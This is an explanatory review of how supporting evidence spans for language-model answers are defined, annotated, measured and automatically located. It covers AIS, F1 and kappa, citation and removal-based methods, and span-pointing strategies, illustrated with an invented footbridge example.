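# Why automatic detection of supporting passages is unreliable, and why people still annotate them

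## What it means to mark the source of an answer

A language model, a program that generates text, can answer a question from documents that a user or a search engine supplies. The answer, called a *grounded response*, should contain only what the documents support. Models sometimes add or distort facts, so anyone who relies on the answer may need to check it. To make checking easier, a person or a program can mark the source of each statement by picking out the exact words in the documents that support it. How well programs do this, and whether people still have to, depends first on what counts as a correct mark.

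Most systems point to their sources much less precisely. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Of these, 43% used whole documents as evidence, 40% used paragraphs, 12% used sentences, and 2% used tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes.

Benchmark builders need finer marks to use as an answer key. For *MiniVer-V* (2026), a benchmark on checking short videos, three graduate students each chose the smallest set of evidence they thought sufficient for a known verdict. Developers who train models to cite need marks as training examples. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues trained models to copy out the relevant source passages before writing. The training data paired source text with output text, and human annotators did part of the pairing.

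Marking sources also matters to readers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined 368,644 response pairs from real conversations with chatbots. Wording that credits a source appeared in 31.9% of them, but only 1.46% contained a link or other evidence that a reader could inspect. The first figure is probably too high, since about a third of the detector's hits in a small audit were false, but that error is far too small to explain the gap. Slobodkin and colleagues report that their shorter, more precise citations cut the effort of fact-checking by more than half.

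### A worked example

Suppose someone asks when the Marden footbridge (an invented bridge) opened and where its designer trained. The model has this source:

1. The Marden footbridge opened to the public on 14 March 1931.
2. Ada Pell designed it for the town council in the mid-1920s.
3. Pell had trained as an engineer in Vienna.
4. Floods closed the crossing for two winters in the 1950s.
5. Since it opened in 1931, the Marden footbridge has carried only walkers and cyclists.

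It answers: "The Marden footbridge opened in 1931, and its designer had trained in Vienna."

A *claim* is one checkable statement in a response, often a sentence or part of one. This answer makes two, the opening claim and the designer claim. An *evidence span* is a continuous stretch of source text that supports a claim, alone or together with other spans. Sentence 1 is an evidence span for the opening claim, and so is sentence 5, which repeats the fact. The designer claim needs sentences 2 and 3 together, because one names the designer and the other says where she trained. An *attribution* is the link from a claim to its evidence spans.

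A *support label* records how far a passage supports a claim. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, used three levels to grade answers in a public evaluation of question-answering systems: full support if the passage backs everything in the answer sentence, partial support if it backs only some of it, and no support if it backs nothing. Sentence 1 gives partial support to the whole answer, and sentence 4 gives none. The label can change when the claims are checked separately, since sentence 1 gives full support to the opening claim and none to the designer claim. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, argue for marking sources for parts of a sentence, because a reader who doubts one of several facts in a sentence must otherwise read the sources for all of them.

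Partial support is the hardest of the three labels to define. Sentence 3 is plainly relevant to the designer claim, but it establishes no part of that claim without sentence 2, which identifies Pell as the designer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, treat every piece of a sufficient set as partial support, and concede that nobody has defined the label precisely. Two careful annotators could label sentence 3 differently without either misreading it.

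### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that much later work relies on, called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A statement *s* is attributable to a set of source parts *P*, which may be documents, paragraphs or sentences, if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". In the example, most people would accept "According to sentences 1 to 3, the designer of the Marden footbridge had trained in Vienna."

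The test works only on a statement that makes sense by itself, and sentences in an answer often do not. The full definition therefore requires first spelling out what the sentence means in context. Rashkin and colleagues call this spelled-out version an explicature. In their example, a dialogue about George Harrison's first solo album, the system replies "he was 25 years old", and the explicature is that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. A reply with no clear meaning in context, or one whose explicature is a question, cannot meet the definition.

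AIS measures whether the source supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. If the town archive showed that the bridge opened in 1932, the claim about its opening date would still be attributable to the source, even though the source was wrong. Rashkin and colleagues also had their raters reject an answer if any part of it lacked support, or if it misled by leaving out important context.

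The definition leaves room for the hearer's judgement, because people differ in what they know and in how much inference they allow. In one of the paper's examples, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and raters must decide whether it supports a total of 558 minutes for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. The sum is right, but to accept the statement, a rater must also know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that the total refers to the theatrical versions.

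*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) used a weaker standard than AIS. Its annotators counted a sentence as supporting evidence if, assuming it was true, it would give more reason to believe the claim. A sentence reporting that Marden's council usually hired engineers from Vienna would meet this standard but not the AIS one, so support figures from the two kinds of study measure different things.

### Enough evidence, and no more

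AIS places no upper limit on the size of *P*, so all five sentences of the example would pass, and so would a whole book that contained them. To be useful, the marked spans must be sufficient for the claim and contain no more than it needs. Li and colleagues split the second requirement in two. No piece of evidence may repeat what another establishes, and there must be as few pieces as possible. Sentence 1 or sentence 5 alone is sufficient for the opening claim, so either is a correct minimal answer and marking both is redundant.

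The two demands conflict in the designer claim. Sentences 2 and 3 look like the minimal set, but sentence 2 reads "Ada Pell designed it", and a reader who sees only those two sentences cannot tell what "it" is. Adding sentence 1 identifies the bridge but also includes an irrelevant date. An annotator could instead mark only the words "The Marden footbridge" in sentence 1, which is shorter but leaves a fragment. Hirsch and colleagues favor sufficiency in such cases and require the source spans to include the noun that an unclear pronoun refers to. Li and colleagues, who want minimal sets, observe that human annotators tend to select extra sentences for context, and they treat human marks as a reference rather than as the truth.

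Marking too little evidence or too much causes problems for readers. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had five people with a computer-science background check 100 claims. When a model chose a fixed set of evidence sentences, participants could not decide in 23% of cases and read more than they needed in 35%. When the model ranked all the sentences and participants could stop once satisfied, these figures fell to 5% and 10%. The study was small, but the fixed sets were clearly often too small for some claims and too large for others.

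Checking minimality is also laborious. Five sentences have 31 non-empty combinations, and forty have about a trillion. Li and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Some benchmark builders use a model to test the two demands. *DocAttriBench* (2026), which covers questions about document pages, hides everything except the marked region to test whether the region is sufficient, then hides only that region to test whether it is necessary. With one of the models, hiding the region made the correct answer less likely in 88.9% of cases. The second test is reliable only if the fact appears once. If sentence 1 were hidden, the opening date would still be readable in sentence 5. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *One Fact, Many Places* that such repetition is common in long documents.

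### Finding, judging and tracing

People often run together three tasks that call for different methods and fail in different ways.

*Finding* takes a claim and a source and produces a location, while *judging* takes a claim and a given passage and produces a support label. A program can succeed at finding in a trivial sense and still fail at judging. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) checked whether each passage that a small model offered as evidence occurred word for word in the source report. This check catches invented quotations but, as the paper notes, does not establish support. For example, a model that quoted sentence 4 as evidence for the opening claim would pass.

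*Tracing* means identifying the passage the model used when it produced the claim. A model might take the year from sentence 5 and then cite sentence 1. The citation is correct, since sentence 1 supports the claim, but it misreports where the year came from. *Citation faithfulness* is whether the model used the passage it cites, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) treats as a question of cause and effect. The word "attribution" makes correctness and faithfulness easy to confuse. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that one research community uses it for sources that back up an output and another for training data that influenced the output. An annotator can find and judge supporting passages by reading the answer and the source, but tracing requires evidence about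 the model.

### Measuring overlap

To score a method, researchers compare its spans with a *gold annotation*, the reference spans or labels that people have usually made. The common measure is *overlap F1*. Precision is the share of the predicted text that lies in the gold span, recall is the share of the gold text that the prediction covers, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

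Sentence 1, which has 60 characters, is the gold span for the opening claim in this example, and a model marks sentences 1 and 2, a total of 120 characters including the space between them. Precision is then 60/120 = 0.5, recall is 60/60 = 1, and F1 is 0.67. When there are several spans, *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives each span partial credit for its overlap and averages the results.

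F1 measures how much text two spans share, not whether the marked span supports the claim. Suppose the model marks only "The Marden footbridge opened to the public". Precision is 1, recall is 42/60 = 0.7 and F1 is 0.82, which is higher than before, even though the span now omits the year and no longer supports the claim. A model that marks sentence 5 scores zero, even though that sentence fully supports the claim.

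### Measuring agreement

Gold annotations are only as good as the people who make them, so researchers usually have several annotators mark the same items and report how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who label nearly everything "supported" will agree often even if they label carelessly. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as

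κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the invented figures below, two annotators label 100 pairs of claims and passages, and each chooses "supported" alone in five of the ten disputed cases.

| Collection | Both "supported" | Disputed | Both "not supported" | Pₒ | Pₑ | κ |
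|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly supported | 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Evenly split | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The annotators agree on 90 pairs in both rows, yet kappa almost doubles. A low kappa may therefore reflect a lopsided collection, confused annotators, or both. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also handle missing labels and more than two annotators, but lopsided labels affect it too.

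Both measures suit support labels, where every annotator judges the same list of items, but free spans have no such list. Calculating kappa requires a count of the cases that both annotators rejected, which for spans means every stretch of text that neither marked. The example source has only 54 words but 1,485 possible spans, even if each must start and end at a word boundary. *Annotation of Emotion Carriers in Personal Narratives* (2020) rejects kappa for text spans on these grounds. Researchers often use F1 instead, treating one annotator's spans as the prediction and the other's as gold.

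Comparing annotators character by character restores fixed units, but then the amount of unmarked text affects the score. If one annotator marks sentence 1 and another marks sentences 1 and 2, they agree on 80% of the 306 characters in the example source, and kappa is 0.55. If the same two marks were in a source of 3,000 characters, agreement would rise to 98% and kappa to 0.66. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) also warns that character-level scores look more optimistic because they count all the unmarked characters.

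Gamma is a specialised measure that finds the best pairing of two annotators' spans, scores the differences in position and category, and corrects for chance. Kasner and colleagues use it alongside F1, but it is undefined when one annotator marks nothing. According to *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024), how to estimate chance agreement for spans remains an open problem, partly because some annotators tend to merge neighbouring pieces of information into one span and some tend to include the surrounding words. James adds that neither F1 nor gamma has a standard scale for what counts as good. An F1 of 0.6 between a model and a human annotator is hard to interpret without knowing the F1 between two human annotators on the same texts.

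## How automatic methods search for a supporting passage

Automatic methods differ in when they look for evidence. A model can name its sources as it writes, or choose them before it starts. Other methods take a finished answer, split it into claims and search the source for each one. These methods can check an answer written by a person or another system, although some need access to a model's internal calculations.

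### Citing while writing

The simplest method is to ask the model for citations in the prompt. The prompt contains the question and a set of numbered passages, and tells the model to end each sentence with the numbers of the passages that support it. The model writes these citations as ordinary text in the same pass as the answer. In the example, it might write 1 after the opening claim, and 2 and 3 after the designer claim. Most systems of this kind cite whole passages because models find it harder to write an exact span than a number.

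Having the model add citations in a single pass takes little compute, but according to *C²-Cite* (2026) the method depends on how precisely the model follows the format in the prompt. The typical error is a missing citation. When Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o this way in *GenerationPrograms*, it left 25.8% of sentences uncited on one set of questions and 40% on another.

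Adding citations to a finished draft seems to reduce the problem. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with citing while writing, mostly using a small Llama model. On questions that need long answers, the most advanced method that cited afterwards covered 75% of the reference citations, while its counterpart that cited during writing covered 37%. The method that cited afterwards also searched repeatedly and verified its citations, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

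On short factual claims, citing while writing scored higher for correctness than citing afterwards (94% against 75%) but covered fewer of the reference citations (27% against 74%). These figures are hard to reconcile because the paper defines correctness as F1, which could not reach 94% if the model had missed most of the reference citations.

### Choosing the evidence first

Slobodkin and colleagues reverse the order by selecting source spans before writing the answer. The model copies out the spans to use, and a program finds them in the documents by matching the text. The model then sorts the spans into groups, one for each planned sentence. It writes the answer one sentence at a time, using the next group of spans and the sentences it has already written. Each group serves as the citation for its sentence.

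In question answering, human raters found that the new method's citations fully supported 94.4% of sentences, compared with 87.6% for a model that cited while writing. In summaries of several documents, the new method scored lower, at 79.9% compared with 89.3%. The comparison puts the new method at a disadvantage because it cited selected spans, while the other model cited whole documents. In the question-answering test, the documents were about 45 times as long as the spans, so they were more likely to contain the supporting words.

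The typical error is to include a detail from the text around a selected span. Raters judged 109 sentences unsupported, but about 42% of these had partial support, and the missing detail was usually in the same source sentence or the next one. In the example, a model that selected only sentence 3 could still write that the bridge's designer trained in Vienna, taking "designer" from sentence 2 without citing it.

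Wan and colleagues track sources more strictly by having a model first write a short program that lists which source sentences to paraphrase, shorten or merge. Other model calls then carry out the program. For the designer claim, the program would merge sentences 2 and 3, and both would automatically become citations. On one question set, F1 for citations rose from 62.7 to 87.1 and every sentence had a source, but the share of reference answers that appeared in the responses fell from 44.0% to 41.0%.

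### Matching by similarity

For a finished answer, a program can compare each claim with each source sentence and return the closest ones. Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2025), in *Think Before You Attribute*, describe matching the words directly as fast but unreliable, because a paraphrase may share few of them. The usual alternative is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes for a sentence so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two such lists, **a** and **b**:

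cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The formula also works on plain word overlap, which is easy to check by hand. Each sentence gets a 1 for every word it contains and a 0 for every other word. The similarity is then the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two word counts, counting repeated words once. "The Marden footbridge opened in 1931" has six words and sentence 1 has ten. They share five, so the similarity is 5/√60, or 0.65. The table gives the results for this claim and for the designer claim, written in full as "The designer of the Marden footbridge had trained in Vienna".

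| Source sentence | Opening claim | Designer claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (opening date) | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 2 (Pell designed it) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 3 (Pell trained in Vienna) | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 4 (floods) | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 5 (opening year and users) | 0.65 | 0.36 |

The method finds both correct sentences for the opening claim. For the designer claim, it ranks sentence 3 first and sentence 5 second, the latter because it names the bridge. Sentence 2 is as necessary as sentence 3 but ranks last, below the text about the floods. A trained embedding would probably capture the link between "designer" and "designed", but it also gives higher scores to sentences that share the claim's topic.

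Similarity also changes little when a small edit makes a claim false. "The Marden footbridge opened in 1932" scores 0.55 against sentence 5, higher than the true designer claim scores against any sentence. So a threshold low enough to accept sentence 3 for the designer claim would also accept sentence 5 as evidence for the wrong year.

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) tested trained embeddings in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*. They embedded each question with its answer, compared the result with every source sentence, and tuned a threshold on a small sample. F1 was 50.9 on SQuAD, where one sentence usually contains the answer, and 19.1 on HotpotQA, where the reader must combine facts from different sentences. A large Llama model prompted to pick the supporting sentences scored 95.5 and 52.5. Both methods did much worse when the evidence was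 spread out, but the embeddings were far behind even on SQuAD.

One remedy is to score pairs of sentences as well as single ones. Batista and colleagues average the embeddings of two quotations, then choose the single quotation or pair whose embedding is closest to that of the claim. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five sentences to 4,950 for a hundred.

A search for the closest passage always returns one, even for a sentence that has no support or needs none. Batista and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict first whether a sentence needs no quotation, one, or several. On the original labels of one dataset, the classifier was right 70.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always answered "one". It clearly beat that baseline only after the researchers corrected the labels by hand, when it was right 95.7% of the time, against 84% for always answering "one".

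### Scoring with an entailment model

An *entailment model* takes a passage and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim follows from the passage, contradicts it, or does neither. To search a source, a program runs the model on every passage and keeps the one that most probably supports the claim. Unlike cosine similarity, this method can separate support from contradiction. A good entailment model would classify sentence 1 as supporting an opening in 1931 and contradicting one in 1932. Schreieder and colleagues found that researchers also rely mainly on entailment models to evaluate attributions that other methods produce.

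The method has trouble with claims that need several passages. For the designer claim, a model that judges one sentence at a time should reject both sentence 2 and sentence 3. Joining sentences solves this, but a long source has too many combinations to try, and the whole text may be too long for the model to read at once. Wan and colleagues ran into this length limit when scoring citations to long documents, and used GPT-4o instead of their entailment model.

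*Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) compares entailment with embeddings for intelligence analysts, who must be able to name the source of anything they report. Three analysts judged the source sentences the two methods had selected for 30 sentences from human-written news summaries. They rated the embedding method's selections as better support, whether each method returned one sentence or three.

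The embedding method also returned more sentences that the analysts marked as refuting the summary. When each method returned one sentence, the rate was 10% for embedding and 0% for entailment. With three sentences, the rates were 10% and 7%. This fits how the two methods work, since a sentence that contradicts a claim is usually about the same subject. However, the embedding model was larger, and both models predate the 2023 tests, so the ranking may not hold for newer models.

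B and colleagues then sorted the refutations by cause. The first two rows below cover both methods, and the others cover only embeddings, with three source sentences for each sentence of a machine-written summary.

| Summaries | Conflicting detail | Information missing or text garbled | Related topic or other cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, human-written, one source sentence | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| News, human-written, three source sentences | 4 | 4 | 6 |
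| News, machine-written | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity reports, general analysts | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Cybersecurity reports, security experts | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Posts and news about disasters | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Most of the conflicting details in the news and disaster texts arose because the source sentence described the same event at another date, when the facts were different. The cybersecurity summaries did not have this problem because each drew on a single report, but the lower-ranked sentences often covered only a related topic.

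Many items in the table show a lack of support rather than a contradiction, and the analysts disagreed about what to count. In the test that used three source sentences for human-written summaries, one analyst marked twelve refutations, another marked two, and the third marked none. The counts are better evidence of which kinds of error occur than of how often they occur.

The study also tested a simple way of choosing evidence first. A program extracted important sentences from the news articles, and GPT-3.5 paraphrased them into a summary. The refutation rate was 5.6%, compared with 13.3% for summaries that GPT-3.5 wrote from the full text. But the search was much easier, because each extract had only about five sentences and the analysts saw three of them.

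### Removing passages

A different approach is to remove a passage and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the calculation behind one such system, AttriBoT, which in simplified notation is

score of passage *i* = log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except *i*)

The model reads the question, the passages and the fixed answer without writing anything new, and the program multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the answer. A high score for a passage means that the answer depends heavily on it.

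Suppose a model assigns the designer claim a probability of 0.80 when given all five sentences. The scores below use invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Sentence removed | Probability of the claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 3.69 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

Here the two necessary sentences rank highest, although sentence 2 shares almost no words with the claim. Removal works less well for the opening claim because the source gives the year twice, so deleting one mention leaves the other. Yuan and colleagues tested this weakness on long documents.

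The method needs one model evaluation for each passage, plus one for the complete source. ContextCite, a widely used alternative, removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to estimate what each passage contributes to the answer. When Yuan and colleagues ran it, they scored the answer on 64 or 128 versions of the source, keeping each block of text with a probability of one half.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show how few model evaluations are needed in theory. They gradually reduce the model's attention to parts of the prompt, and use derivatives in random directions to estimate the effect of removing each part. If the model is "stable", which roughly means that complicated interactions between parts have little effect, the number of evaluations for an error of about ε grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε and does not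 depend on the length of the prompt. For ε = 0.01, this expression is about 215, which must be multiplied by an unstated constant. They also prove that no method of the same general kind can do substantially better. Their experiments used a small Llama model and a small retrieval task, so it is still uncertain how much computation the method would save on large models.

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, checked whether the passages identified by removing text really support the answer. The program divided each source into five chunks and scored the same answer seven times, once with the full source, once with no source, and once with each chunk removed. For each sentence in the answer, it returned the chunk whose removal most lowered the sentence's average log probability. The scoring models had not written the answers,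 so the results show how a second model depends on the source.

Three annotators then rated the chunks returned for 120 sentences that the source supported. The chunk gave full support in 58% of cases and at least partial support in 82.5%. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86. On another sample, a language model rated 88.1% of returned chunks as giving at least partial support, compared with 16.4% of randomly chosen chunks.

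Removing chunks therefore usually leads to the right part of the source, but each chunk was about a fifth of a text of up to 1,800 tokens, so a reader might still have to search several hundred tokens for the evidence. The human ratings also leave out unsupported sentences, even though the program returns a chunk for those too.

To detect unsupported sentences, Bouke compared how probable each sentence of the answer was with the full source and without it. If a sentence is almost as probable without the source, the source may not support it. Bouke measured success by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen unsupported sentence as more likely to be unsupported than a randomly chosen supported one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

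On RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people had marked the unsupported parts, this comparison scored 0.745, and an entailment model that read one chunk at a time scored 0.721. MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker, scored 0.792 when it read one chunk at a time and 0.831 when it read the whole source, which suggests that reading chunks separately loses useful information. A language model acting as judge scored 0.853.

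The method takes little computation only in its simplest form, which compares the full source with no source and does not locate a passage. With a small model, this comparison took about 429 billion arithmetic operations per sentence, against 20,376 billion for the judge. Adding the chunk removals and a larger model raised the total to 17,897 billion, while MiniCheck needed 717 billion to read the full source.

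Bouke describes two ways the method can fail. If the support is split between chunks, removing any one of them may have only a small effect. An unsupported sentence on the source's topic can also look supported, because removing the source can make the sentence less likely. The scores are least reliable when the model can answer from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) found that the scores separated claims based on a passage from remembered ones with an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.67.

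### Reading attention and hidden states

The last group of methods uses the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it builds a *hidden state* for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. *Attention weights* set how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. These methods can use either to link words in the answer to words in the source.

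Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, average the attention weights from one middle layer of the model. For each token in the claim, they keep the two source tokens with the highest weights and discard any that stand alone. They then choose the passage with the highest total as the evidence. A program can instead use hidden states, computing the cosine similarity between the vectors for the source tokens and the claim tokens. *FACTUM* (2026) uses both attention weights and hidden states to check a citation. It averages the hidden states of the source tokens, weighted by attention, and compares the result with the hidden state of the citation token.

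High attention does not always indicate evidence. Models often give large attention weights to punctuation or to the marker at the start of the text. Ding and colleagues try to filter these out by discarding isolated tokens. In an example from *ReFilter* (2026), the answer was "Iraq", but an older system gave nearly all its attention to a few tokens that were often not the answer.

Reading order causes another error. Most language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state for "designer" in the example contains nothing about Vienna, which comes later in the sentence. Ding and colleagues use a grammatical parser to find the other words in the same statement and combine their attention weights. With one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy at choosing the right passage from 79.4% to 93.3% on one dataset, and at choosing the right sentence from 70.9% to 84.6% on another.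 Removing the passages that the improved method chose lowered the answer's log probability by 6.17 on average, close to the 6.41 from an exhaustive removal search. In both datasets the answers mostly repeat the source word for word, which makes the links easier to find.

Hirsch and colleagues set a harder task, finding the exact supporting spans in whole documents. The spans found by comparing hidden states supported only 13.1% of the facts in summaries and 18.0% of those in answers to questions, as measured with an entailment model. Earlier work had found this technique more accurate than prompting GPT-4, but only for choosing the right paragraph. When Hirsch and colleagues instead prompted a language model to copy out the supporting words, the figures rose to 49.7% and 65.4%.

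## How a language model points to a place in a text

When a model copies out the words that support a claim, a program has to find those words in the source. This is easy if the copy is exact and the words occur only once, but models often change the words they copy, and the same words may appear in several places. A model can instead give a pair of character positions or a sentence number, but these methods also produce errors.

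### Why a generative model cannot simply point

A *token classifier*, an older kind of language model, can easily give locations because it labels each token in a text, for example as "evidence" or "not evidence". The fortieth label belongs to the fortieth token, so a run of "evidence" labels is a span with a known beginning and end. However, developers need a large set of labelled examples for each task and must retrain the classifier whenever the labels change, as Štulc and Drchal (2026) explain in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*.

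A generative model can attempt a new task from written instructions alone, but it outputs only new text, one token at a time, and no output token has a fixed link to a place in the input. Suppose a model is given the five sentences about the Marden footbridge and answers "1931". The year appears in sentences 1 and 5, and the answer doesn't show which one it refers to. A program has to match the output to the source afterwards.

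### Tagging, indexing and matching

*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) groups the ways of prompting a model for spans into three strategies. In *tagging*, the model copies the whole source and puts markers around the spans. In *indexing*, it gives the start and end positions as numbers. In *matching*, it copies only the spans, and a program searches the source for them.

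The table shows how a model could mark sentence 3 as evidence that the bridge's designer trained in Vienna. Character positions count from 0, and the second number is the position just after the span.

| Strategy | Example output | Output length in characters | Length here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | `… in the mid-1920s. <ev>Pell had trained as an engineer in Vienna.</ev> Floods closed …` | n + 28m | 334 |
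| Indexing | `121:163` | 17m | 17 |
| Matching | `{"text": "Pell had trained as an engineer in Vienna."}` | 13 + m(29 + l) | 84 |

Here *n* is the length of the source, *m* the number of spans and *l* their average length. The constants come from Semin and colleagues' output formats, which include a category label that the examples omit. Only tagging requires more output as the source gets longer. To mark the same sentence in a source of 30,000 characters, a model would write 30,028 characters with tagging, but still 17 with indexing or 84 with matching.

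Tagging and matching both require an exact copy, but when models copy text, they tend to correct typing errors and change capital letters, and they sometimes even correct false statements. In one of Semin and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B had to mark the place names in a sentence from a dataset that puts spaces around hyphens. The source read "Saint - Gaudens", but the model returned "Saint-Gaudens". It had identified the right town, but the search failed because that string does not occur in the source.

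Indexing avoids copying the text, but the model must count characters, which is difficult because it processes tokens instead of single characters. When one model marked an error in a Czech translation, its span began two letters into one word and ended one letter into another. Semin and colleagues then inserted the character position before each word of the source, and the model marked whole words.

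Matching is also ambiguous when a string is repeated. If the model returns "1931", the program finds two matches and cannot choose between them. The usual remedy is to ask the model for an occurrence number as well, so that "1931, occurrence 2" means the year in sentence 5. The model still has to count, but only the occurrences of that string.

Semin and colleagues compared the strategies on four tasks, two of which appear in the table below. In the first, the model had to mark the names of people, organisations and places. The second was an artificial task designed to include repeated strings. The model had to find certain phrases among about 100 random words, but only where a particular word was or was not next to them. The scores are overlap F1 in percent, and a character counts as correct only if its category is also right.

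| Method | Names, Llama-3.3-70B | Repeated phrases, Llama-3.3-70B | Names, GPT-5-mini | Repeated phrases, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 82.8 | 79.5 | 74.3 | 73.0 |
| Indexing | 27.7 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 48.8 |
| Indexing, positions shown in source | 70.0 | 84.4 | 78.9 | 83.2 |
| Matching | 81.7 | 48.5 | 79.0 | 48.4 |
| Matching with occurrence number | 81.6 | 86.5 | 79.5 | 76.4 |

Plain indexing scored lowest in three of the four columns and about the same as plain matching in the fourth, where GPT-5-mini looked for repeated phrases. Showing the positions in the source raised its score by at least 34 points in every column. The occurrence number raised Llama's score on repeated phrases by 38 points but made almost no difference for names, which rarely repeat in such short texts.

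Letting a model reason before it answers removes some of the trouble with counting. With reasoning switched on, the small Qwen3-8B model's score at indexing names rose from 19.1 to 69.8. It sometimes listed every character with its number, and on some texts it reached its 16,384-token limit before answering.

None of the four tasks involved choosing evidence for a claim, so the scores are more useful for comparing ways of pointing to a place in a text than for predicting how well a model would mark evidence.

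### How exactly models copy

The names in these tests averaged about nine characters. Evidence may be a sentence or a paragraph long, which leaves more room for mistakes. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, computer code and random keys, and accepted only exact matches. The best large model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, succeeded on 56% of the contract clauses.

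Models made two main kinds of error. Some changed a token in the middle of a passage. For example, one model changed a capital P in a random key to a lowercase p. Others copied correctly but continued past the end of the requested passage. A model could also stop too early, and one returned only the first sentence of a laboratory procedure when asked for the complete procedure.

In the contract test, the model had to find the right clause and put it in a required format, as well as copy it. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised the smallest model's score on contracts from 5.7% to 90.1%. This suggests that many of its earlier failures came from not knowing where the expected clause ended or how to present it.

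Whether a copy counts as exact also depends on the matching rule. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of quotations from clinical guidelines, accepts a quotation that is identical to the source, or that becomes identical once a program has standardised details such as capitals, dashes and runs of spaces. It also accepts a quotation that leaves out words, as long as an ellipsis marks the gap and the remaining fragments occur in the source in the same order.

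Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EVis+*, checked 1,338 passages that their system had quoted from research papers in eight collections. The system used GPT-5-mini to summarise findings and quote the supporting text. The checking program ignored differences in capitals, punctuation and hyphenation, but only 24.1% of the passages were verbatim. Another 41.9% were at least 90% similar to a passage in the papers, and 26.8% were 60% to 90% similar. The program found no adequate match for the remaining 7.3%.

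The program found a match of at least 60% for every quotation from two of the collections, but for only 76.2% of the quotations from papers on microalgae.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on climate science papers. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) reports that 7.7% of the model's evidence spans were less than 80% similar to anything in the source. Without the model's interpretations of tables and figures, which may have no matching text, the share was 1.4%. The study did not measure how many of the other spans were exact.

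Approximate matching can find many altered copies, but it cannot separate harmless changes from serious ones. Suppose a model quotes sentence 1 of the example as "The Marden footbridge opened to the public on 14 March 1932." One of the 60 characters is wrong, so the similarity is 1 − 1/60, or about 98%. A program that accepts near matches would link the quotation to sentence 1, even though the year is wrong. Showing the source text instead of the model's copy at least gives the reader a chance to notice the error.

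### Allowing only words from the source

*Constrained decoding* prevents altered copies by limiting which tokens the model may write. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then converts the logits into probabilities, so that token *i* with logit *z*ᵢ has the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. A program can set the logit of a forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The probabilities of the permitted tokens then rise in proportion until they add up to 1.

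Semin and colleagues apply this to matching in a method called LogitMatch. The model writes freely until it reaches a quoted span. The first token of the span must occur in the source. After that, the model may write only the next token of the source or a closing quotation mark, which ends the span.
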